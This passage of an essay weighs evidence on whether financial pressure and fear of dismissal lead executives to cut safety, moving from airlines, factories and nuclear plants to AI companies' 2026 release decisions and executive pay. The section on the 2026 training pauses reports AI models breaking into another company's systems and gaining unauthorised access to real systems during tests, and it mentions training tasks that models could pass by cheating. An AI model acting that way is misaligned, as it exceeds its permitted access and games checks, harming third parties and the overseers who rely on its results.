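Airlines provide evidence on rarer and more serious accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating profit margin. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially the smaller and medium-sized ones in the group. Because profit was measured a year earlier, the accidents are less likely to have caused the low profits.

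Rose had 30 years of data, but the average airline had a fatal accident only about once every six years, too rarely for a precise estimate based on fatal accidents alone. She therefore also counted nonfatal accidents that seriously injured people or damaged an aircraft. Near misses were more common but a less reliable measure, because a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one.

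Low profits and tougher competition did not have the same effect. When the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, some people expected safety to suffer. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that Rose projected the earlier accident trend and found that actual rates after deregulation were close to the projection or slightly below it.

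Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a pattern similar to Caskey and Ozel's among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal, which the study based on the airline's recent performance. According to BYU, each 10 per cent deviation from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident.

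This result and Rose's finding that the least profitable airlines had the most accidents could both be right, because a persistently unprofitable airline can be close to its own modest goal. Madsen's pattern also fits the worked example, where the danger is greatest near the threshold. But he doubts that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target, and thinks that people take risks to reach goals without noticing. In that case, a secure job would not necessarily remove the danger. If failing executives had been gambling to save their jobs, airlines far below their goals might have had more accidents, but they did not.

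### When outside scrutiny makes work safer

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used much the same OSHA data and found fewer injuries at companies covered by more analysts, the opposite of what might be expected if forecasts put managers under pressure. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, a drop equal to 16.4 per cent of the average. In the version that *Management Science* later published, companies with more coverage also had fewer injuries, particularly where internal governance was weak and few workers belonged to unions.

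Large, well-run companies might attract more analysts and also have fewer injuries. To account for this, the 2018 draft looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged, which was unrelated to safety at those companies. Their injury rates afterwards were 33 per cent higher than those of similar companies that kept their analysts. The direction of the effect is persuasive, but its size is surprising because a company typically loses only about one analyst in a closure or merger.

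Analysts may improve safety because accidents cost shareholders money. Companies with more analyst coverage were more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract, and their managers discussed safety more often on calls with investors. Local analysts, who can visit a site more easily, had a larger effect than distant ones.

Both results could be true. Bradley and colleagues still found fewer injuries after allowing for whether a company had just met its forecast. Analysts might encourage managers to run safer factories in general but also give them a reason to rush when a forecast is within reach. Closeness to headquarters seems to have a similarly mixed effect. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2020 study in which sites that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer workplace violations, but more when managers were under pressure to meet a forecast.

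Nuclear power offers a test of how market pressure affects safety in an industry where an accident could be catastrophic. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that remained under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

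The likely reason is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each idle day loses a lot of money. Hausman explains that preventing a fault that would shut the plant down is good for profit as well as safety. The regulated utilities had less to lose because they could pass many of their costs on to customers.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed the data on unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give good reason to doubt that market pressure made the reactors less safe, but weaker reason to believe it made them safer.

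Hausman limits her claims because nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, and owners would not pay the full cost of one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She warns that an owner who expects the plant to shut soon might skip repairs, because few future profits would be left to protect. AI companies lose money when a service fails, so they have a similar reason to keep it running. But a model that could help someone build a weapon can remain available and profitable unless someone can force the company to withdraw it.

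Private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them, have a reputation for cutting costs. Yet *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries at publicly traded companies fell by 11 to 15 per cent after private equity firms bought them. The decline appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Safety inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

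Injuries may have fallen because managers take better care of workers once they no longer have to satisfy the stock market every quarter. The drop was largest at companies where short-term pressure had probably been strongest, including those followed by many analysts and those whose large shareholders traded frequently. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that analysts improve safety. Cohn and colleagues call the short-termism explanation speculative, because the same companies may have differed in other ways.

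A buyout doesn't usually make a chief executive's job more secure, because the new owners control the board and can dismiss the chief executive without other shareholders' agreement. Yet injuries fell consistently, which suggests that fear of dismissal isn't enough to make workplaces dangerous. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored the business more closely, in some cases including safety. The owners also had a reason to care about safety, because companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way to sell. An insecure executive may therefore behave carefully if the people who can dismiss them see the safety record and expect to profit from a good one.

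Injuries fell less when the new owners replaced the chief executive, which suggests that the improvement did not depend on hiring a new one. This doesn't show that dismissal harms safety, since owners may have replaced the leaders of the companies with the worst problems.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

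The majority staff of the US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, and their final report in September 2020 identified pressure over costs and schedules as one of five main themes. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing aircraft, and in 2011 Boeing responded by updating the 737 instead of designing a replacement. The investigators concluded that this competition led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

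They also found a financial reason to play down the new software. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds.

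Besides commercial pressure, the committee's staff described engineers' mistaken assumptions, Boeing's failure to share information with the regulator and airlines, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators, who examined the first crash, listed nine contributing factors, none of which was commercial pressure. The factors included the software's reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part, poor maintenance records and the crew's difficulty in handling several alarms at once.

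None of these investigators attributed the design decisions to an executive's fear of dismissal. When Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021, the US Justice Department blamed two of the company's technical pilots for deceiving the regulator and said senior management had not facilitated their misconduct. The House investigators did find signs of fear among lower-level employees. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on the regulator's behalf, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

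The consequences of a decision can arrive after the chief executive who made it has left. Jim McNerney led Boeing when it launched the MAX programme and stepped down as chief executive in 2015, three years before the first crash. His successor, Dennis Muilenburg, led the company when the aircraft entered service and lost his job in December 2019. The threat of dismissal after an accident could have encouraged Muilenburg to be careful, but it had little influence on McNerney, who made the early decisions.

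The case resembles the earlier example of an AI company deciding whether to allow four more weeks of testing, except that there is no record of a chief executive hurrying in order to keep the job. It is also only one case, and investigators spent 18 months on it because the aircraft crashed. Many other manufacturers work to tight budgets and schedules without such a disaster, and nobody studies them as closely.

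### From workplace injuries to AI harms

Harm from an AI model is often much harder to trace than a workplace injury. An employer can usually identify the injured employee and knows where the accident happened, the law may require a record of it, and an insurer may raise the company's premiums. Unions, insurance premiums and government contracts all weakened the effect of earnings pressure on injuries, and most people harmed by AI have no equivalent protection. The effect could therefore be larger at AI companies than in factories, although no study has measured it.

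Studies of pollution may be a closer guide, because pollution, like harm from AI, falls on people outside the company. According to UCLA Anderson Review, *Meet, Beat, and Pollute* (2022) found that American companies released 15 per cent more toxic material when their profits were close to analysts' forecasts than when they were far above or below. Neither a chemical plant's neighbours nor someone whose bank is attacked with the help of an AI model can negotiate working conditions at the company involved. But regulators can measure a plant's emissions, whereas there is no agreed unit for the risk in a newly released model.

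Employees' interests also differ across industries. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* links share options for ordinary workers to lower injury rates, perhaps because they encourage people to stay and cooperate. Many employees of AI companies own shares too. But factory workers who help prevent an accident may be protecting themselves, whereas AI researchers who ask for a delay are mostly protecting strangers and may reduce the value of their own shares.

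The research on forecasts applies most directly to publicly traded AI developers. Now that Anthropic is listed, stock analysts can judge its results against their forecasts every quarter. Based on the older evidence, analysts could make the company more careful if they asked about testing, or more hurried if they asked only about revenue.

Researchers who want to know whether pressure on executives affects safety at AI companies will have to study the testing and safeguards behind each release, because an answer based on accident counts would come too late to be useful. Caskey and Ozel could detect a 12 per cent difference because their tens of thousands of site records included a great many injuries. Suppose each of five leading AI companies has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident every year. The industry would then have about one accident every 20 years. If pressure on executives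 raised the risk by 12 per cent, it would cause roughly one additional accident every 167 years.

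## What release decisions at AI companies show

A handful of decisions at AI companies are documented well enough to examine what the company cut or kept, who decided, whether that person's job was at risk and what else could explain the choice. A company's own documents are good evidence of what it promised, but they put its motives in a favourable light. A few former employees have spoken under their own names. Much of the other evidence comes from unnamed staff quoted in the press, who may know things no document records but whose motives readers can't check.

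### Google's hurried chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google's demonstration contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March, but called it an experiment and made people join a waiting list.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023, citing employees and internal documents, that one tester had called Bard a pathological liar. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing AI products for ethical risks, had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and approved only a limited launch. In both accounts, the people who reviewed the risks did not make the final decision.

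There is no public evidence that anyone had threatened Sundar Pichai's job before the launch. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have enough votes to decide whether he stays, had joined meetings about Google's response to ChatGPT, but The New York Times reported that Pichai had invited them. People publicly called for him to leave about a year later, after Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and the company turned the feature off.

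Those calls can't explain a decision made in 2023. They also followed an embarrassing product rather than a late one, so a chief executive who took them seriously would have had a reason to test more. ChatGPT's threat to Google's search business is a simpler explanation for the hurry, because it would have worried any chief executive, however secure.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before the launch date the company's leaders had set. Three unnamed people told The Washington Post that members of the team had felt pressure to rush. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

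A member of the testing team, whom OpenAI put forward to speak anonymously, largely confirmed the timing and said a week had been enough, but called the schedule "squeezed". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The dispute is therefore about whether the short schedule made the tests worse, and outsiders can't settle it without knowing which tests the team would have run with more time.

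OpenAI also took some precautions. In April the testing team agreed on a fallback plan with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the process and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI held back some audio and video features for further safety work. The fallback plan protected the public from a bad result, but it also protected the launch date, because OpenAI would have released the earlier version on schedule.

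The board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned to his job six months before OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Most of the directors who had voted against him were gone by the launch and most of the staff had backed him, though the dismissal might still have left him nervous. No published account describes the new directors threatening him over the launch date. Competition more obviously influenced the date, which was one day before Google's annual developer conference.

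Two former employees criticised OpenAI publicly. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said the company had repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. In these remarks, both blamed the company's priorities, and neither mentioned anyone's fear of dismissal.

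An OpenAI spokesperson promised more time for testing. Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers were given six months for GPT-4 but later sometimes had less than a week.

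*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) cites eight unnamed people who described shorter tests, fewer resources and less thorough work. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, and a company can start testing early versions before a model is finished. But if these accounts are right, greater efficiency explains only part of the change. The article presents competition as the background and does not mention pressure on Altman's job.

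That same month, OpenAI announced that it would stop checking models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example to swing an election (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). This evidence is firmer than the accounts of unnamed staff because it comes from the company itself. It shows that OpenAI narrowed its testing before release, but not that anyone did so to keep a job.

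### Anthropic narrows its promise to wait

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to delaying in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

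"Highly capable" covers only models that could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic had such a model and a less careful rival were two weeks behind, neither promise would apply. A safety team could still ask for four more weeks, but no commitment would require the company to agree.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change was smaller than it looks. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and a footnote in the previous version had already allowed it to relax its standards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They also write that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Even so, they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic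 more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the directors. The people who could remove Dario Amodei therefore knew that he was loosening the promise. Fear of dismissal could still have influenced him if the directors had been pressing him to move faster, but there is no evidence that they were. Semafor reported that one board member defended the new system for avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

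Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. His account matches the policy, but both come from a company with an interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic was also preparing for a situation it feared but, as it acknowledged in the policy, had not yet faced.

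Around the same time, Anthropic took a large commercial risk on a different issue by refusing to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using the models, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. An executive mainly worried about disappointing investors would probably have avoided that fight. But the refusal also had a commercial benefit, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

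### Models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, so they could look for weaknesses before attackers did.

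The new safety policy did not require this decision, and Anthropic wrote in the model's safety documentation that the policy was not the reason for it. Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. For the first time, it had held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on 24 February, the day the new, looser policy took effect. Someone judging Anthropic only by its written promises would therefore have underestimated its caution in this case. In a later revision, Anthropic (2026) stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

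The restriction lasted about two months. In late May the company said it had made quick progress on safeguards and would offer similar models to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). The government imposed this suspension, so it is not evidence of how cautious Anthropic's executives were.

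OpenAI also limited a release that summer. Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, according to two unnamed people quoted by The Information. The publication linked the new practice to the Trump administration's confrontation with Anthropic. If the government was the reason, the decision involved less personal risk for Altman, because a chief executive can more easily explain a delay to directors when officials have asked for it.

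A company may also keep a model to itself for reasons other than safety. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to release (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Using a model only for in-house research could protect the public from a risk or give the company an advantage over its rivals, and could easily do both.

### The training pauses of 2026

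OpenAI confirmed on its website that it had paused some training in summer 2026. The trouble began during internal work, when models did things they were not supposed to do. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built for long tasks that had failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew staff access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

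In a more serious incident later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerous enough at cyberattacks to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

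OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures widened the safety margin. According to SmarterX, Altman said publicly that the company had always promised to act if models' capabilities advanced faster than safety work.

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses two weeks later, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company halted training of unreleased models for several weeks. In its own, narrower account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which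 models practise, and had since resumed most of this training.

Anthropic also described an earlier freeze, which may be better evidence of how it behaves without outside scrutiny. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than staff could check. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Separately, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. The summer's incidents had not yet happened, so public embarrassment over them can't explain these decisions. This account comes from the company's own article defending its record.

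Nolan notes that both companies paused while reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around $1 trillion, which would have been a bad time to slow down if their chief executives had expected to lose their jobs over any delay. The pauses count against the strongest version of Stuart Russell's claim that investors would fire a chief executive who stopped racing. But Russell was talking about abandoning the race, which is much more drastic than pausing for a few weeks.

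The August pauses are also compatible with fear of dismissal. In the worked example, an executive becomes more willing to test when an accident is more likely to be discovered during their tenure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, directors, customers and officials were watching for another incident, and a second one might have threatened Altman's job more than a two-week delay. Pausing was easier still for Anthropic because its main rival had already paused, which makes a pause safer for a manager's reputation under Scharfstein and Stein's theory of herding.

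Neither company paused for long. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of announcing its pause. Days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

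### Do secure leaders keep wider safety margins?

The best available comparison suggests that companies run by controlling founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, do less on safety than rivals whose leaders can be dismissed. If job insecurity were the main reason companies cut safety, the founders' companies should do more.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts assessed each company on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table shows the five companies whose leaders' job security is described above.

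| Company | Who could remove its leader? | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Grade for risk assessment, July 2026 | Reviewers' concerns about its safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directors, most of whom a trust elects | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | Weakened its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Directors whom a nonprofit foundation appoints | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Weakened its promise to pause; leaders can override safety advisers |
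| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, whom the board can dismiss | C (2.01) | C | C+ | Weakened its promise to pause; unclear who can stop a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | In practice nobody, without Zuckerberg's votes | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | Weakened its promise to pause; danger thresholds hard to measure |
| xAI | In practice nobody, without Musk's votes | F (0.65) | D | D− | Crossing a danger threshold triggers no set procedure for release decisions |

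The two companies with controlling founders average 0.99, compared with 2.32 for the other three. The gap also appears in the grades for risk assessment, the one of the index's six categories closest to the testing part of the safety margin. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Five companies are too few to show that secure founders are *worse* for safety. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so if founder control had no connection with the grades, the two founder-controlled companies would still have the two lowest grades one time in ten. The result also depends on who counts as secure. Amodei is well protected from ordinary investors, and counting him with Zuckerberg and Musk cuts the gap by more than half, raising the secure group's average to about 1.5 and lowering the other group's to about 2.1.

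The grades are an imperfect measure of the safety margin as well. The reviewers relied on public material and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little could get a low grade. Bebchuk and Stole's theory predicts that insecure managers will spend too much on work that outsiders can see, which might raise the grades of companies whose leaders can be dismissed. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's pauses. Russell was one of the seven reviewers, but the pattern doesn't support his argument about investors.

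The changes over time are harder to attribute to job security. Between winter 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ while xAI's fell from D to F. Zuckerberg and Musk kept control throughout, so a change in their job security can't explain why the grades moved in opposite directions. xAI changed in other ways, notably when SpaceX bought it in February.

According to the Future of Life Institute, all four of the other companies in the table weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, and some made their promises depend on what competitors did. The four include Meta, where Zuckerberg has more protection from removal than the leaders of the other three. A pressure that all four companies share, such as competition, explains the retreat better than job insecurity, which hardly affects Zuckerberg. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities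 grow* (2026) interprets the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

Founders' beliefs may explain much of the difference in grades. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about its direction, and then gave a trust the power to choose most of their company's directors. Their concern about safety could have led to both Anthropic's higher grade and its chief executive's weaker protection from dismissal. In that case, giving a similar trust power over Meta's board would not necessarily make Zuckerberg run Meta as Amodei runs Anthropic. Beliefs can also justify moving quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, yet he works there and says the company is trying its best.

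The companies also differ in age and resources. Musk founded xAI in 2023, so it has had less time to build a safety team than Google DeepMind, which dates from 2010. Lack of money can't explain Meta's low grade, because in January 2026 the company planned to invest $115 billion to $135 billion that year. The index does not include Microsoft, whose chief executive most closely matches those in the older studies of dismissal.

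Meta's record shows that a secure founder can tolerate delay. In 2025 the company repeatedly put off its largest model, Behemoth, and in March 2026 it reportedly postponed another, code-named Avocado, from that month to at least May. *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named 'Avocado'* (LexisNexis) cites three unnamed people who said the new model had fallen short of competitors' performance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on 8 April.

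In both cases the reported problem was quality, not safety. Zuckerberg's job security apparently let him wait for a more competitive model, but that is weak evidence about whether he would wait for tests of rare dangers. The delays may have been more uncomfortable for the people below him. Senior executives blamed the team behind Meta's Llama 4 models for Behemoth's slow progress, according to press reports summarised by Fortune (2025).

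The comparison gives good reason to doubt that job insecurity is the main cause of differences between AI companies, but it does not rule out an effect. Zuckerberg might spend even less on safety if investors could dismiss him, and Altman might spend more if nobody could dismiss him. The GPT-4o tests and similar episodes could have gone differently under an executive whose job was more secure, but the published evidence points more directly to competition and launch dates as causes.

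### The stock market's first reactions

SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026, so investors can judge their leaders daily by trading the stock. Anthropic listed on 19 November and had not completed a quarter as a public company by early December. SpaceX's share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, so it is a poor guide to what investors think of xAI's release decisions.

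The clearest sign of how investors might react came shortly before Anthropic's listing. Its third-quarter revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Mowshowitz still called this growth disappointing, and he reports that Anthropic fell by about 4 per cent on the news in prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

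Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so a 4 per cent fall would be worth almost $39 billion. But Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to customers' complaints about Anthropic's models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and he doesn't blame safety work. The drop shows how high expectations had become, but it isn't evidence that investors punish caution. Bettors on a prediction market also may not behave like shareholders.

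Meta offers a more direct example of a reaction to delay. Its shares fell after the reports that its Avocado model had been delayed, according to *Meta's 'Avocado' AI Model Delayed Amid Performance Issues Against Competitors* on SentiSense, a feed for investors. The reports also said that Avocado had performed worse than its rivals, so investors may have been reacting to the model's performance rather than the delay, and a single fall in the share price isn't enough to tell which.

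Before Anthropic listed, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested that analysts might call the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first, but also that investors might pay more for a company with a reputation for safety. Both are guesses, and no newly listed AI company's shares are known so far to have fallen because it delayed a model for safety reasons. The summer's training pauses can't test either guess, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time. Rushing can also hurt a company's share price. Google's $100 billion fall followed a visible mistake in its rushed announcement of Bard, although investors may also have feared that Google was losing to OpenAI.

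## Paying executives so that safety counts

Some AI companies have now listed their shares, so their executives have a daily share price to worry about, and the terms of their pay affect how much they worry. Share awards can encourage executives to rush a launch in two ways. An executive whose shares vest soon after a launch can sell them while investors are pleased and before any hidden fault comes to light. Executives also usually lose unvested shares if they are dismissed, so they have more to lose if a launch is late.

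Suppose a chief executive has $20 million of shares vesting in March, and a successful launch would raise the share price by 5 per cent. Launching in February would add $1 million to the value of the shares when they vest. Delaying the launch until April would mean missing that gain in March, even if the delay did the company no lasting harm.

### What happens in the quarter when shares vest

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested whether chief executives invest less when they are about to receive shares they can sell. They used the shares and options due to vest in each quarter, since boards had mostly set those dates years earlier. Share sales would have been a poor test, because an executive who expects bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

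The sample covered 26,724 quarters of American chief executives' tenures, based on pay records for 2006 to 2010. When the value of equity due to vest in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, and their companies' spending on research and equipment grew more slowly. The difference came to about $1.8 million a year at a typical company with $856 million of assets, or 11 per cent of average investment when both are measured relative to assets.

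Companies were also more likely to issue encouraging profit forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards. The companies were then more likely to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly, but no more likely to beat them by a wide margin. Caskey and Ozel found more workplace injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts. Vesting dates may therefore affect safety, but neither study tested that link.

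Edmans and colleagues found no sign that the cuts were part of a wider drive to reduce waste, since other costs did not fall relative to sales. The result also held for awards made at least two years before they vested, and boards could hardly have predicted that far ahead when good projects would be scarce and timed the vesting to match. Still, Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that such cuts destroy long-run value.

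In 2004 a new American accounting standard required companies to count stock options as an expense. To avoid part of the charge, 723 companies let old options vest immediately. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner compared companies that had to comply earlier with those that had more time, a difference that depended only on when their financial years ended. Early vesting led the typical company to cut investment by $14 million. Over the next year, chief executives exercised 65 per cent more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

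These two studies measured the effect in very different ways and got similar results, so a coincidence is unlikely. Neither measured safety spending. But testing an AI model is like research, because the cost comes now and any benefit comes later, so executives with shares about to vest might cut testing for the same reason.

Executives also seem to care about losing unvested pay. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) studied the same accounting change and found that it let chief executives leave with an extra $1.5 million in shares and options. The proportion who left voluntarily rose from 6 to 19 per cent. Unvested pay therefore seems to keep executives in their jobs, as Laux's theory assumes, but the study does not show that they rush products out to avoid losing it.

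### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Its holder gains if the share price rises above that level, but loses no more if the price collapses than if it ends slightly below that level. Boards use options to encourage cautious executives to take more risks, which may include risks with product safety.

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that companies were more likely to recall a product when options had made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay over the previous two years. According to a press report quoted in *Stock options* (2016), raising that share from 25 to 75 per cent increased the chance of a recall by 35 per cent.

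The companies made food, drinks or medical devices, and NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* explains that the study counted only the regulator's two more serious classes of recall. Recalls are an imperfect measure of carelessness, because a company that searches carefully for defects may recall more products than one that ignores them. Boards at companies with risky products may also prefer to pay in options. Of these studies, this one is still the closest to the AI question, because it measured harm that could reach customers rather than money spent.

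The link was strongest for new chief executives, while founders were "more or less immune", according to Adam Wowak. If AI companies are similar, replacing options with shares, which at least lose value when a gamble fails, would change the behaviour of a newly hired head of AI more than that of a founder like Mark Zuckerberg.

### Pay that outlasts the job

Making executives wait longer for their shares would help, but most would still have sold them before the once-in-a-century accident described earlier. If the wait were extended from five years to ten, the chance that an executive still held the shares when the accident happened would rise from about 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

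Longer vesting can also backfire, as Laux described, if the executive fears dismissal. He finds that his remedy, letting shares vest early but delaying their sale, works better than cash severance. Both make dismissal less frightening, but only the shares give executives a reason, while still in the job, to care about what happens after they leave. He also warns that a legal minimum vesting period could make executives more short-sighted.

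Boeing already does something like this for its outside directors. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that part of their pay consists of stock units that turn into shares only after they leave the board. If Boeing had applied a similar rule to chief executives, with a long enough wait after they left, Jim McNerney would still have had pay at stake when the first 737 MAX crashed, three years after he stepped down. But executives paid this way would have much of their wealth tied to one company and to their successors' decisions, so they would probably demand more pay.

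### Tolerating early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how to pay someone to try new methods that may not work at first. He concludes that the best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. The person also needs job security, and quick feedback to know when to give up on a bad idea.

A simple example shows why. A manager works for two periods and can use a familiar method, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, or try a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good, succeeding 90 per cent of the time, or bad, succeeding 10 per cent of the time, so the first attempt has only a 50 per cent chance of success. But if it works once, it has an 82 per cent chance of working again, and if it fails, the manager can go back to the familiar method.

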